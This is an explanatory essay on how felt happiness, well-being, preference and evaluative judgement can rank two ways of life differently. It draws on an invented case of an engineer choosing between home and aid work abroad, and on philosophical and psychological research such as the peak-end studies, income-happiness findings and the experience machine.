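# Well-being, Happiness and Evaluative Judgement: How They Rank Ways of Life Differently

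## Four standards for ranking two ways of life

A way of life is a long-lasting pattern of work, relationships, commitments and daily experience that a person could have instead of another. People compare ways of life when they consider a move, a marriage or a change of career, and they can use different standards. Felt happiness is how good or bad the person's experience is, and well-being is how good the life is for the person living it. Preference is which life the person wants more, and evaluative judgement is which life the person thinks, on reflection, is better. These standards often give the same ranking, so people can usually talk about a "better" or "happier" life without much harm from mixing them. Philosophers, economists and psychologists study the cases where the rankings differ.

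Ruth, an invented example, is a 38-year-old water engineer who has to choose between two lives. In one she stays in the town where she has lived for fifteen years. She works for the local water company, gets home by five, swims with the same friends every Thursday and lives ten minutes from her sister. In the other she goes abroad for at least ten years to run a programme that repairs wells in a district where children still die of cholera. The hours are long, and she would see her friends for two weeks each summer. She expects to be tired and often lonely, but she thinks it is the most important work anyone will ever offer her.

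Suppose Ruth correctly forecasts that staying would feel better, both from day to day and over the years. Most evenings she wants to stay, and if she had to decide tonight, she would turn the post down. Yet whenever she goes through the reasons, she concludes that going would be the better life, and she can explain why.

| Standard | What it compares | Which life ranks higher | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
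| Felt happiness | How good or bad Ruth's experience is | Staying | No, if her forecasts are right |
| Well-being | How good each life is for Ruth | Staying or going, depending on the theory | Yes |
| Preference | Which life Ruth wants or would choose | Staying, going by what she wants tonight | Partly: some authors use "preference" for her considered ranking, which puts going first |
| Evaluative judgement | Which life Ruth considers better, for reasons she could state | Going | No |

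The gaps in the table are not paradoxical. The economist Amartya Sen began *The Standard of Living*, two lectures he gave at Cambridge in March 1985, with several similar gaps between one way of doing well and another, including "You could have got the life you wanted, without being happy."

### What each standard means

Felt happiness is a psychological state, like depression or calm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Happiness* (2011) separates this from a second use of the word, for a life that goes well for the person leading it. Calling a life happy in the second sense is a value judgement. Two people who agree completely about how Genghis Khan felt may still disagree about whether he had a happy life, if one thinks that getting what you want is what counts and the other thinks that evildoing impoverishes a life. Surveys often ask about a third thing, life satisfaction,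 which is a person's overall verdict on how their own life is going. Ruth might well report more life satisfaction abroad, but the first row of the table covers only how she would feel.

Well-being, which covers much more than health, is what is ultimately good for a person. It is also called "welfare" or "prudential value", and Lin (2022) treats "quality of life" as another synonym. The entry for Ruth is open because philosophers disagree about what is ultimately good for a person. A guide from the research project Happiness and Well-Being gives the example of a driven medical researcher who makes important discoveries but is stressed and frustrated much of the time. If only pleasure and freedom from suffering benefit a person, she may be doing rather badly. If getting what she wants benefits her, she is probably doing well, and she may also be doing well if realising her potential is what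 counts. Ruth abroad would be in much the same position, though a good part of what she wants is at home. We would need a theory of well-being to fill in her entry, however much we knew about her days in either place.

A preference is a disposition to want or choose one option over another. The word gives more trouble than the other three, because careful writers use it for quite different things. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four concepts:

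- An enjoyment comparison: Hausman's dog Itzhak prefers ground beef to dry food, in that he enjoys it more.
- A comparative evaluation: a politician prefers one policy to another, in that she judges it superior.
- Favouring: a hiring rule gives preference to one group, whatever anybody likes or thinks.
- A choice ranking: a diner prefers the soup, in that she takes the soup when she could have had the salad.

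Favouring has no bearing on Ruth, but the other three standards do, and their results differ. She would enjoy staying more, she would choose staying tonight, and she judges going to be better. Hausman argues that preferences in economics mostly are, and should be, "total" comparative evaluations, which are rankings that include every consideration the person thinks relevant. He returned to this view in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), after challenges from Erik Angner and Francesco Guala. Ruth prefers going in this sense. Hausman also holds that a total ranking determines what a person chooses unless the person makes a mistake in acting on it. So if Ruth did turn the post down tonight, either she failed to act on her ranking or her ranking left out something that matters to her. That may be the correct description of Ruth, but asking whether people choose what they judge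 better requires separate words for choice and judgement. "Momentary preference" is a useful term for what a person wants or would pick at the moment of choice, whether or not they stand by it later.

An evaluative judgement is a person's considered view that one option is better than another, for reasons they could state. Ruth can judge that staying is better for friendship but that going is better overall, and the table records her overall verdict. The verdict is hers, not her neighbours'. Sen makes this distinction for living standards, where a person's own assessment can differ from one based on the values common in her society. He sees no paradox in that, since the two assessments are answers to different questions. Ruth can also be wrong that going is better. She may have overrated the programme or underrated what fifteen years of friendship are worth.

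### A good and what brings it about

The short commute in Ruth's town life is good because of what it leads to, such as an evening with her sister, rather than in itself. Philosophers call a thing instrumentally good for someone when its value comes from its connection with something else, and intrinsically good when it is worth having in itself. In his introductory book *Happiness and Well-Being*, Chris Heathwood prefers the words "derivative" and "basic", partly because causing a good is only one of the connections that matter. An anaesthetic is good for a patient because it prevents pain. A negative test result is good as a sign of health, and an evening can be good because it contains good moments.

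Heathwood also gives a test for whether something is a basic good. We imagine that a person gets it without any of its usual effects or accompaniments, and ask whether it still seems good for them. Winning the lottery doesn't benefit someone who at once loses every penny in a foolish investment, and going to the dentist twice a year doesn't benefit someone with no teeth. So neither is a basic good, and a short commute fails the same test.

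Friendship is a harder case. If Ruth kept her friends but got no pleasure, comfort or help from them, some people would feel that nothing of value was left, which suggests that friendship is good for her only because of what it brings. Others would feel that being close to people who know her was still worth something, which suggests that friendship is good in itself. Each person can use the test to reach a view, but it doesn't settle who is right.

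The same distinction helps prevent a common mistake about happiness. If Ruth says "happiness is being near my friends", she has offered a theory about what makes her happy but hasn't said what being happy is. The distinction also explains how one fact about a life can count under several standards even though the standards differ. Ruth's Thursday swims may cause felt happiness, form part of her well-being, be something she wants, and be among the reasons she gives for staying.

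### Good for Ruth, and good

When Ruth judges that going is "better", she could mean that it is better for her, or that it is the better life overall, counting the children who would not catch cholera. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* uses the words "good for" to distinguish well-being from other kinds of value. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good and good for the people it reaches without being good for the giver.

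Heathwood illustrates the gap with a student, Korva, who is deciding whether to give up meat. He assumes there are strong moral reasons against buying meat from factory farms. In one future she keeps eating it, rarely thinks about the matter and feels good about herself. In the other she gives it up for good. She enjoys her meals less, her friends tease her and she sees less of them, and her health suffers because she does not know how to eat well without meat. Heathwood expects readers to agree that the first life is better for Korva and the second morally better, and he leaves aside which one she should choose. Ruth can likewise hold, without contradicting herself, that staying would be better for her and that going would be the better life.

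People can also want things beyond their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) points out that people have preferences about social justice, tradition and how others fare, and that these influence what they choose. It concludes that one cannot tie preference closely to both welfare and choice.

A minority of philosophers doubt that "good for" is a distinct idea from "good". G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that when I call a pleasure good for me, I can mean only that the pleasure is good, or that my having it is good. Thomas Hurka has recently revived the argument. Eden Lin has replied to him and to Kris McDaniel, defending the view that we can understand what it is to be good for someone without analysing it in terms of what is simply good. *Good-For and Good-Simpliciter*, a survey by Abma, shows that the dispute continues. The outcome makes little difference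 to Ruth's case, because even a follower of Moore can ask how much of the good at stake lies in Ruth's own life and how much in the lives of the villagers.

### When two standards conflict

Two standards conflict over a pair of options when they rank them in opposite orders. Felt happiness ranks staying above going, and Ruth's evaluative judgement reverses that order, so these two standards conflict.

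Many differences between standards fall short of this. Two standards may both rank staying higher, one by a wide margin and the other by a narrow one. One standard may rank the two lives equal while another ranks one of them higher. A standard may also give no ranking at all. Sen describes a rule that often leaves lives unranked: a life ranks higher if it has more of some valuable thing and no less of any other. Suppose that friendship and achievement are both parts of well-being, and that one of Ruth's lives has more friendship and the other more achievement. The rule does not rank these lives, so until somebody specifies how much each part counts, well-being gives no order that could conflict with another standard's.

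If a person is unhappy in the life she wanted, her case shows that wanting and happiness are different things. The two standards conflict only if another life was open to her at the time, one she wanted less but would have been happier in. Some hard choices involve only one standard. Someone offered a highly paid job many miles from friends and family may be weighing one part of their well-being against another, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example.

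The standards also have to rank the same pair of options. Sen gives an example of a false conflict, illustrated here with made-up numbers. In the first year, a person would get 8 units of enjoyment from one basket of goods and 10 from a larger one. In the second year they enjoy everything less, and the same baskets would yield 4 and 6. They have the smaller basket in the first year and the larger one in the second. Judged by which basket they prefer, they are better off in the second year, since they would choose the larger basket at any time. Judged by enjoyment, they are better off in the first, with 8 units against 6. Yet within each year, both standards rank the larger basket higher. The results differ because the preference ranks only baskets, while the enjoyment figures rank each basket together with the year in which the person has it. A fair comparison in Ruth's case has to rank whole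 lives under each standard, including any change in how much she is able to enjoy.

Two standards can agree on almost every comparison and still conflict on one that matters to a particular person. Suppose Ruth ranks ten possible lives by felt happiness and then by her own judgement, and the two lists differ only in the order of the fourth and fifth lives. The lists agree on 44 of the 45 possible pairs. Spearman's rank correlation, the usual measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two positions. Here it is 1 − 12/990, or about 0.99. But if the fourth and fifth lives are staying and going, and these are Ruth's only real options, the two standards rank them in opposite orders.

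Survey answers show something of this pattern. In *What do you think would make you happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues gave respondents hypothetical choices between two alternatives. They asked which one respondents would choose and which they expected to give them greater subjective well-being, the researchers' term for happiness as people report it. The two rankings usually coincided, but the exceptions were systematic, so careless answering is unlikely to explain them all. One of the factors the study identified was a predicted sense of purpose, a large part of what draws Ruth abroad.

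## Happiness as feeling and as satisfaction with one's life

Ruth expects to feel better if she stays in her town, but she might well report more satisfaction with her life if she went abroad. Philosophers disagree about which choice would make her happier. On one theory, happiness is a balance of pleasure over pain. On another it is a lasting emotional condition, and on a third it is satisfaction with one's life as a whole. Ruth would be happier at home on the first two theories, but she might be happier abroad on the third.

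### Three theories of happiness

Hedonists hold that a person is happy to the extent that their pleasant experiences outweigh their unpleasant ones. This is a claim about a state of mind, so they can still think happiness is only a small part of what is good for us. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people a life of simulated pleasure, is mainly an objection to the view that well-being consists only of pleasure. The best argument for hedonism about happiness is that the pleasantness of our experience plainly matters to us. If someone's days are pleasant from morning to night, it is hard to see what more we could mean by calling them happy.

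The hardest case for hedonism, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a deeply distressed woman who keeps herself constantly busy. Most of her hours are pleasant, and she breaks down in tears only in the occasional quiet moment. Hedonism would count her as happy because her experience is pleasant on balance, though few people who knew about the tears would agree. Trivial pleasures are also a problem, since eating a cracker is pleasant but doesn't seem to make anyone happier. Haybron (2001), in *Happiness and pleasure*, argued that hedonists count too many pleasures as happiness, and that moods do not reduce to pleasure.

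Hedonists also have to explain what all pleasures have in common. Tiberius and Li, in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2023), ask what the pleasure of reading a great novel shares with the pleasure of eating chocolate. Fred Feldman answers that the person is pleased about both. But a woman who used to miss appointments without remorse may be glad that she now feels guilty about missing one, even though her guilt is not a pleasure.

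Haybron's own theory is that happiness is a person's overall emotional condition. Its opposite is depression or anxiety, whereas the opposite of pleasure is only unpleasantness. He includes joy, absorption in what one is doing, and tranquillity, but excludes pleasures that don't affect the person's emotions. On this theory, the busy woman is unhappy, as she seems to be. The best argument for this view is that emotional conditions go deeper than passing pleasures and so influence more of how a person thinks and acts. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus made a similar distinction when he allowed his students to groan about a headache, as long as they did not groan "in the centre of your being".

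A harder case for Haybron is a mood that a person is prone to but does not currently have. Two men might spend an equally calm fortnight on a beach, though one of them would have panicked at the first piece of bad news. Haybron thinks that a propensity for anxious or cheerful moods is part of how happy someone is, so the nervous man is less happy even if no bad news comes. Hedonists see no difference between the two fortnights, and several other philosophers also deny that a propensity is part of happiness. Haybron (2022) returned to the problem in *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect* and introduced a category of "functional conditions" to deal with it.

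The philosopher Wayne Sumner is the main defender of the life-satisfaction theory. He holds that happiness is a positive response to the conditions of one's life, with a cognitive part, judging that one's life is going well on balance, and an affective part, finding it rewarding. One argument for the theory is that people care about the shape of a life as well as the sum of its moments, and may think a happy ending counts for more than a happy middle. The stronger argument is that satisfaction depends on what the person cares about. An artist who suffers a great deal for her work, but doesn't much mind suffering, can affirm her life wholeheartedly.

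The artist is also the hardest case for the theory. If she is severely depressed, it sounds odd to call her happy, however sincerely she endorses her life. Satisfaction can also change when nothing in a person's life has. A woman who thinks of a friend's messy divorce may be very satisfied with her own marriage and her life. If she thinks instead about neighbours who earn more and take exotic holidays, she may be less satisfied. It is unclear which of these judgements reflects how happy she is.

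Many psychologists define subjective well-being as a combination of life satisfaction, satisfaction with particular areas such as work, and positive and negative feeling. This leaves out less than feeling or life satisfaction alone, but the parts may matter for different reasons, and a single total doesn't show which part has changed. Ordinary usage doesn't settle what happiness is either. When Jonathan Phillips, Luke Misenheimer and Joshua Knobe described characters with exactly the same feelings and satisfaction, people rated those living good lives as much happier than those living bad ones. Some respondents seem to use "happy" partly as moral praise. Someone comparing two lives can therefore avoid the word and ask separately how each would feel and how satisfied they would be with it.

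### Adding up moments, and remembering them

To rank lives by how they feel, we need a way of adding up moments. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) proposes one. It distinguishes "decision utility", which economists usually infer from people's choices, from "experienced utility", which is pleasure and pain as Jeremy Bentham understood them. In the paper's example, a man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. The two toasters therefore have the same decision utility but very different experienced utility.

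The unit of their account is instant utility, which is how good or bad a single moment feels, with zero for a moment that is neither. They then state three conditions for ranking whole episodes:

- Adding a neutral stretch to an episode does not change its value.
- Making a moment feel better never makes the episode worse.
- Replacing one stretch of an episode with a better stretch improves the episode, whatever comes before or after.

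A ranking meets these conditions if and only if it orders episodes by

U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is the instant utility at time t. The function v never falls as instant utility rises, and it is zero for a neutral moment. It is there because a discomfort rating of 8 need not be twice as bad as a rating of 4. If the differences between ratings are meaningful, with a further condition to that effect, we can drop v and simply add up the ratings over time.

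The order of the moments does not affect the total. A bad year followed by a good one counts the same as a good year followed by a bad one, provided the ratings already include any effect that one year has on how the other feels. Kahneman and colleagues apply this measure only where somebody has separately judged that experience is what matters. They did not offer it as a measure of a whole life, and people who care about happy endings will not accept it as one.

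People's memories of an episode follow a different rule, known as the peak-end rule. In experiments by Kahneman and his co-authors, the average of the worst moment and the final moment was a good predictor of how people remembered an episode, and its length had little effect. An early study by Carol Varey and Kahneman shows how this can reverse a ranking. They gave subjects series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly recorded every five minutes by someone going through something unpleasant, such as loud drilling. The table compares two of the series, counting each rating as five minutes at that level.

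| | Shorter episode | Longer episode |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort ratings | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 |
| Length | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Total discomfort (rating × minutes) | 75 | 95 |
| Worst rating | 8 | 8 |
| Final rating | 8 | 4 |
| Average of worst and final | 8 | 6 |

The longer episode contains everything in the shorter one plus five more minutes of discomfort. Its total discomfort is higher, but the average of its peak and final discomfort is lower, and subjects judged it much less unpleasant.

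In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested whether people would act on such a memory when the pain was their own. They recruited 32 male students at the University of California. In the short trial, each student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. The long trial, with the other hand, began the same way but lasted another 30 seconds, during which the experimenter secretly warmed the water by about one degree. The warmer water was still unpleasant, but less so for most students. Half the students had the long trial first. The students expected a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

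Twenty-two of the 32, or 69%, chose the long trial. If they had been trying to minimise their pain, none would have. The students also turned a dial throughout to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14, and these readings support the peak-end explanation. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the last half-minute, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11, who felt little or no improvement, split six to five in favour of the short trial. The dial did not produce the result, since 24 of 37 new participants who did not use one also chose the long trial.

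On average, the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but they wrongly said that it had caused less discomfort overall. Kahneman and colleagues call choosing the long trial a mistake. Good evidence for this comes from unpublished experiments in which people read descriptions of the two trials side by side and almost always chose the short one.

A longer and more painful episode could still be the better one to have if the memory of it matters enough. Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman ran a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. For a random half of them, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute, which was mildly uncomfortable but for many patients less painful than what came before. Those patients remembered the procedure as less bad. If the milder memory spares a patient weeks of dread before the next colonoscopy, the extra minute may lower their total discomfort.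 The students who held their hands in cold water had no such benefit.

These episodes lasted minutes, and the people in them were passive. Kahneman and colleagues warn that the exact pattern may be specific to situations of this kind, so Ruth may not remember ten years abroad by their worst day and their last. But her forecasts probably rest partly on memory. If she once spent three months on a similar project and it ended in triumph, she may remember those months as happier than they were.

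### A verdict on one life

Life satisfaction is less directly tied to moments than feeling is. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to answer "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?" on a scale from 0 to 10. This generally takes half a minute or less, according to Plant (2020) in *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?* The Day Reconstruction Method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and score how they felt in each, takes about 40 minutes. This difference in time is one reason why satisfaction is the most common measure, and why people often mistake it for a measure of feeling. The rankings in the *World Happiness Report*, for example, are based on people's evaluations of their lives.

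Being satisfied with one's life often feels pleasant, but Plant (2023), in *Can I Get A Little Less Life Satisfaction, Please?*, argues that this feeling can't give satisfaction special importance. If it did, other pleasant feelings would matter just as much, and measuring only satisfaction would be like measuring only how happy people are on Tuesdays. Satisfaction has its own claim to importance because it is a judgement. Haybron, in an earlier paper that Plant quotes, says that even chronically gloomy philosophers could be satisfied with their lives if they think their work worthwhile and care more about that than about pleasure. He also imagines people in small towns who lead pleasant lives but are dissatisfied because they long for the city. Ruth at home could end up much like them.

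Life satisfaction is a judgement about one life, whereas Ruth's judgement that going is better than staying compares two. Her satisfaction also depends on how good she thinks a life has to be. Suppose she would give her life at home 6 out of 10 for how well it measures up to what she cares about, and the life abroad 7. At home she thinks 4 is good enough. Abroad, where she would see every day how much more the programme could do, she would want 7. Her life would be two points above her standard at home and would only just meet it abroad. She could then be more satisfied at home while still thinking that the life abroad is better.

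One of Haybron's main criticisms of life satisfaction is that it depends on the standard by which people judge their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man with cancer who is more satisfied with his life than he was before the diagnosis, because he now puts more weight on gratitude and fortitude, though he may believe that he is worse off. Haybron's other main criticism is that people have no settled way of adding up the different things they value. Looking at the same ups and downs, someone might reasonably rate their life a four or a seven.

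Plant thinks neither criticism should worry someone who believes that each person is the authority on how their own life is going. On that view, people may add things up and set the standard however they like. Plant adds that if satisfaction is the judgement that one's life is going well, Haybron's cancer patient would be contradicting himself. This reply works for the philosophical theory but is a weaker defence of the survey question, because a person can say "I'm satisfied" and mean "I've no complaints", as the patient does. The score then doesn't measure even his own opinion of how well he is doing.

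### Could satisfaction be what is good for us?

Some philosophers and social scientists go further and hold that life satisfaction is what well-being consists in. The attraction is that nobody else gets to overrule you. Plant's example is a struggling artist who is poor, often rejected and miserable, but who firmly judges that painting is a better life for her than accountancy would be. It is uncomfortable to insist that she would be better off as an accountant. Plant calls the idea behind this "subjectivism", meaning that people decide for themselves what makes their lives go well. (Other authors use the word more broadly, for any view on which a person's good depends on their attitudes.)

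Plant, who is most sympathetic to hedonism, rejects the life-satisfaction theory for two reasons. First, it makes well-being depend on whim. Suppose you decide on Monday that all that matters is having studied some philosophy, which you have done. On Tuesday you decide that all that matters is being King of England, which you are not. Your life has gone from as good as possible to as bad as possible, though only your opinion has changed. Second, the theory makes well-being very easy to improve. Governments could leave people's health and income as they are and encourage them to take a rosier view.

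Defenders can answer that no one changes their standards like this. Plant replies that a theory of well-being should also give the right result in imaginary cases, and that if this one were true, people would have every reason to start changing their standards. A more promising answer is to restrict which judgements count. Sumner counts satisfaction only if it is authentic, meaning that the person is informed about their life and has formed their view of it without manipulation. On this view, someone who is satisfied only because they don't know about their partner's affairs is not doing well. But a fully informed and independent person could still decide that their life is going well because Paris is the capital of France, and a defender who rules out that reason is deciding for people what may matter to them.

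Defenders could also require sincerity, so that you must believe something matters, not merely say so. This seems the best of the replies, because people can't usually choose their beliefs and so couldn't quickly wish themselves into perfect well-being. Plant objects that the requirement also ties people's well-being to beliefs they would like to lose. A gay man with a strict religious upbringing may be unable to shake the belief that his relationships are wrong, even though he wants to. If only sincere verdicts count, his life is going badly. The requirement also doesn't address standards that change slowly and sincerely, as they can when people adjust to having very little.

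Plant's other reason is that the theory leaves out too many creatures. A baby or a dog cannot form a view of its life as a whole. If well-being consists in such views, a dog whose owner sets it on fire is no worse off. Defenders have several possible replies:

- They could credit all sentient creatures with views about their lives, which is hard to believe of infants.
- They could ask what the dog would think if it were able to judge its life. Plant answers that this imaginary judge would not be the dog, and that we could equally ask what Mount Everest would think.
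- They could say that well-being is happiness for babies and satisfaction for adults. They would then have to explain why pleasure stops being good for a child once it can assess its life.
- They could accept that dogs and babies have no well-being, if the case for the theory were otherwise strong enough.

The objection about babies and dogs seems harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on anyone choosing strange standards. Plant still wants researchers to use satisfaction surveys while they look for something better, since most adults' judgements of their lives probably contain a lot of information about how well those lives are going.

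### What money does to each

Income is a good test of whether satisfaction and feeling differ in practice, because researchers have measured both in very large samples. Kahneman and Deaton (2010) distinguish emotional well-being, the quality of a person's everyday experience, from life evaluation, what the person thinks about their life. They used more than 450,000 responses to a daily survey of Americans in 2008 and 2009. People's ratings of their lives rose steadily with income. Their reports of feelings such as enjoyment, worry and sadness on the previous day also improved, but only up to about $75,000 a year. On those figures, a rise in income from $100,000 to $200,000 would tend to go with a higher rating of one's life but no improvement in everyday feelings.

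Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, challenged the second half of that result. The study prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones, typically three times a day, to report how they felt at that moment. Average feeling kept rising with the logarithm of income, well beyond $200,000.

The two sides then worked together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, reanalysed the phone data and found flattening only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to a statistically insignificant 0.34 above it. At the 30th percentile it hardly changed, and among the happiest people it became steeper. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers attribute the earlier result to questions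 that were too easy. In the 2010 data, people on high incomes averaged 89% of the maximum score for positive feeling, so the questions could measure unhappiness but could not distinguish contented people from very happy ones.

The exception for unhappy people is doubtful. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, notes that the collaborators took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study rather than estimating it from the phone data. When Arslan estimated the shape from the data, a curve was not clearly better than a straight line, and any flattening seemed to start only above $200,000, where there are few participants. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, also reports evidence for a plateau at around $200,000.

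So the well-known claim that money stops improving people's days at $75,000 is probably wrong for most people. But income is still more closely linked to satisfaction than to feeling. In a worldwide survey cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, income had a correlation of 0.44 with people's evaluations of their lives, but only 0.17 with positive feeling and −0.09 with negative feeling. Killingsworth and colleagues also report a weak link with feeling in the phone data, with a correlation of 0.09 and a gap of about five points on a 100-point scale between typical people with household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. That is roughly four doublings of income, so each doubling goes with a little over one point. These figures compare people with different incomes, and don't show how much happier a given person would become if their income rose.

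### When the same number means different things

All these comparisons assume that people use the answer scale in roughly the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares happiness surveys to cheap thermometers. They may all be inaccurate, but if their errors are unrelated to place, their average readings will still show that Minnesota is colder than Florida. The method fails when the errors differ by place. French people might report less happiness than Americans because they tend to describe things less positively, even if their lives are just as pleasant. High American satisfaction scores may partly reflect a norm of being grateful for what one has.

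A change in how people use the scale over time would be harder to notice. On one well-known account, measured happiness in the United States has not risen significantly since at least 1947, despite an enormous increase in incomes. Americans' lives may not have become happier, or their lives may have improved while they came to expect more before giving an 8, and we cannot tell which from the averages alone.

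Plant cites surveys in which 96 to 99% of people answer the life satisfaction question, and work by Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald showing that people who report more dissatisfaction with a job are more likely to leave it. These results suggest that people can rate how satisfied they are and that their ratings are not arbitrary. They don't show that a rating of 7 means the same thing to different people, or to the same person ten years later.

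Ruth faces the same problem. If she reports a 7 at home this year and a 7 from abroad in five years' time, her life may be no better, or it may have improved while her standards rose. She could avoid this by rating both lives on the same evening and by the same standard. But she would then be comparing the two lives directly, which the usual satisfaction question doesn't require.

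## Well-being and the wider idea of a good life

Which of Ruth's two lives is better for her depends on which theory of well-being is true. Philosophers also disagree about whether a life can be better without being better for the person who lives it. If it can, Ruth may have to give up some well-being to lead the better life.

### Four theories of well-being

Heathwood states hedonism about well-being in three parts. Pleasure is the only thing that is good in itself for a person, and pain the only thing that is bad. The value of a pleasure or pain depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts. The value of a life for the person living it is the sum of these values. This view is separate from hedonism about happiness.

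This adding up has a strange result. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart imagined a life like an oyster's, with very little consciousness and only a trace of pleasure, which lasts so long that its total pleasure exceeds that of any human life. Few people would choose it, but Heathwood thinks it would be better, and argues for this with a series of lives. The first is a superb life of 100 years. The second lasts twice as long and is 95% as good in each year, so it contains 1.9 times as much good and seems clearly better. Each later life is again twice as long as the one before and 95% as good per year. After about 90 doublings, a year is worth only 1% of a year in the first life, yet each life seemed better than the one before. Anyone who still prefers the first life has to say where the argument goes wrong.

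The desire theory has the same structure, with the value of a life again being a sum. In the theory's simplest form, it is good for you when something you want happens and bad for you when something you are averse to happens. Stronger desires and aversions count for more. You don't have to feel satisfied, or even know that your desire has come true. Derek Parfit gave the example of meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. If the stranger recovers years later and Parfit never hears of it, the simple theory implies that Parfit's life has gone better, which is hard to believe. Heathwood, who favours a desire theory, would count a satisfied desire only if the person is aware that it has come true.

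The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses another of Parfit's cases, in which a free and plentiful drug gives no pleasure but makes you crave the drug intensely every morning. Taking it would add thousands of satisfied desires to your life. Some desire theorists avoid counting this as a benefit by giving priority to "global" desires, which are about the shape of one's life as a whole. Most people would rather not be addicts, so on this version the drug is bad for them. Other desire theorists appeal to what people would want if they had all the relevant information.

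Objective list theories hold that some things benefit people whatever their attitudes to them. James Griffin's list has accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relationships. Perfectionists, who follow Aristotle, explain the list by saying that these things are good for us because they develop human nature. The main objection is that someone may neither enjoy nor want a good on the list. Heathwood describes Ira, a contented autistic man who kept up friendships through his twenties because people had told him to. He never enjoyed them, never wanted them and got nothing else out of them. Heathwood thinks they clearly did him no good, and concludes that nothing benefits a person unless it involves some positive attitude of theirs. Philosophers call this the resonance constraint. Some list theorists accept it and say that friendship and knowledge benefit only people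 who enjoy or want them.

According to value-fulfilment theories, which Valerie Tiberius and others have developed, a person does well by living up to their own values. Values differ from desires. A smoker may badly want a cigarette and hate wanting it, so under these theories smoking it need not be good for her. In work with Alicia Hall, Tiberius counted only "appropriate" values, which suit the person's emotional nature and would survive new information. These theories can seem too high-minded because, as Heathwood points out, a few joyful minutes watching two puppies play make someone's day better whether or not puppies have anything to do with their values.

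Whether a person's happiness can differ from their well-being depends on the theory. In the table, happiness means a balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience.

| Theory | Happy but doing badly? | Unhappy but doing well? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No | No |
| Desire satisfaction | Yes, if what they most want has not happened and they don't know it | Yes, if they get what they want and it makes them miserable |
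| Objective list | Yes, if they lack other goods on the list | Yes, if they have enough of the other goods, though most lists include enjoyment |
| Value fulfilment | Yes, if their pleasures have little to do with what they value | Yes, within limits, since their values have to suit their emotional nature |

Even hedonists about well-being have to accept that happiness and well-being can differ if they think of happiness as an emotional condition. The distressed woman who stays busy from morning to night would then be unhappy but still doing well, because her hours are mostly pleasant.

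Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman is a standard example of someone who is happy but may be doing badly. He dies content, believing that his family loves him and that his business is thriving. In fact, his wife is unfaithful, his children only pretend to love him, his partner is embezzling from the firm, and the neighbours know all this and pity him. Hedonists have to say that nothing went wrong for him, whereas the simple desire theory implies that a great deal did, because he wanted a loving family and didn't have one.

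### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine turns the businessman's situation into a choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces his 1989 version, in which friendly beings from another galaxy offer to connect you to the machine for the rest of your life. You would seem to write a great poem or to love someone who loved you back, and you would not remember having connected. Other people can use the machine too, so you needn't stay behind to help them. Nozick's original 1974 version let people out every two years, but some readers refused to connect because coming out would be depressing, a reason that has little to do with the value of reality.

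Philosophers often present the example as a quick refutation of hedonism. Written out in full, the argument has several steps:

1. Life in the machine would feel at least as good as life outside it.
2. If only the way experiences feel matters to well-being, then life in the machine would be at least as good for you.
3. Most reasonable people would nevertheless refuse to connect.
4. The best explanation is that being in touch with reality matters to them for its own sake.
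5. The best explanation of its mattering to so many people is that it is good in itself for them.
6. So the way experiences feel is not all that matters to well-being.

The last steps depend on "best explanation" because the conclusion doesn't follow from people's choices alone. Most people also care about wealth, but that doesn't show that wealth is good in itself. The argument applies to any theory on which only states of mind count. The desire theory is less vulnerable to it, because someone who wants to write a great poem does not get what they want by hallucinating one. But the desire theory awkwardly implies that anyone who does want to connect would be better off in the machine.

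Hedonists have mostly attacked steps 4 and 5. Matthew Silverstein argued that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. The full version of this argument requires the doubtful claim that only pleasure ever moves people. A weaker version is more plausible. Nozick told readers to disregard any distress they might feel at the moment of connecting, but people often struggle to disregard short-term distress, as when they put off going to the dentist.

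The Stanford Encyclopedia recommends a different reply for hedonists. People who constantly aim at their own pleasure tend to get less of it, because they can't become absorbed in a book or a game. So hedonists should expect people to be happier if they believe such activities are valuable in themselves, and the belief could be useful without being true. This reply may be right, but it explains away one intuition by relying on others, and hedonism rests partly on the intuition that pleasure is good for us.

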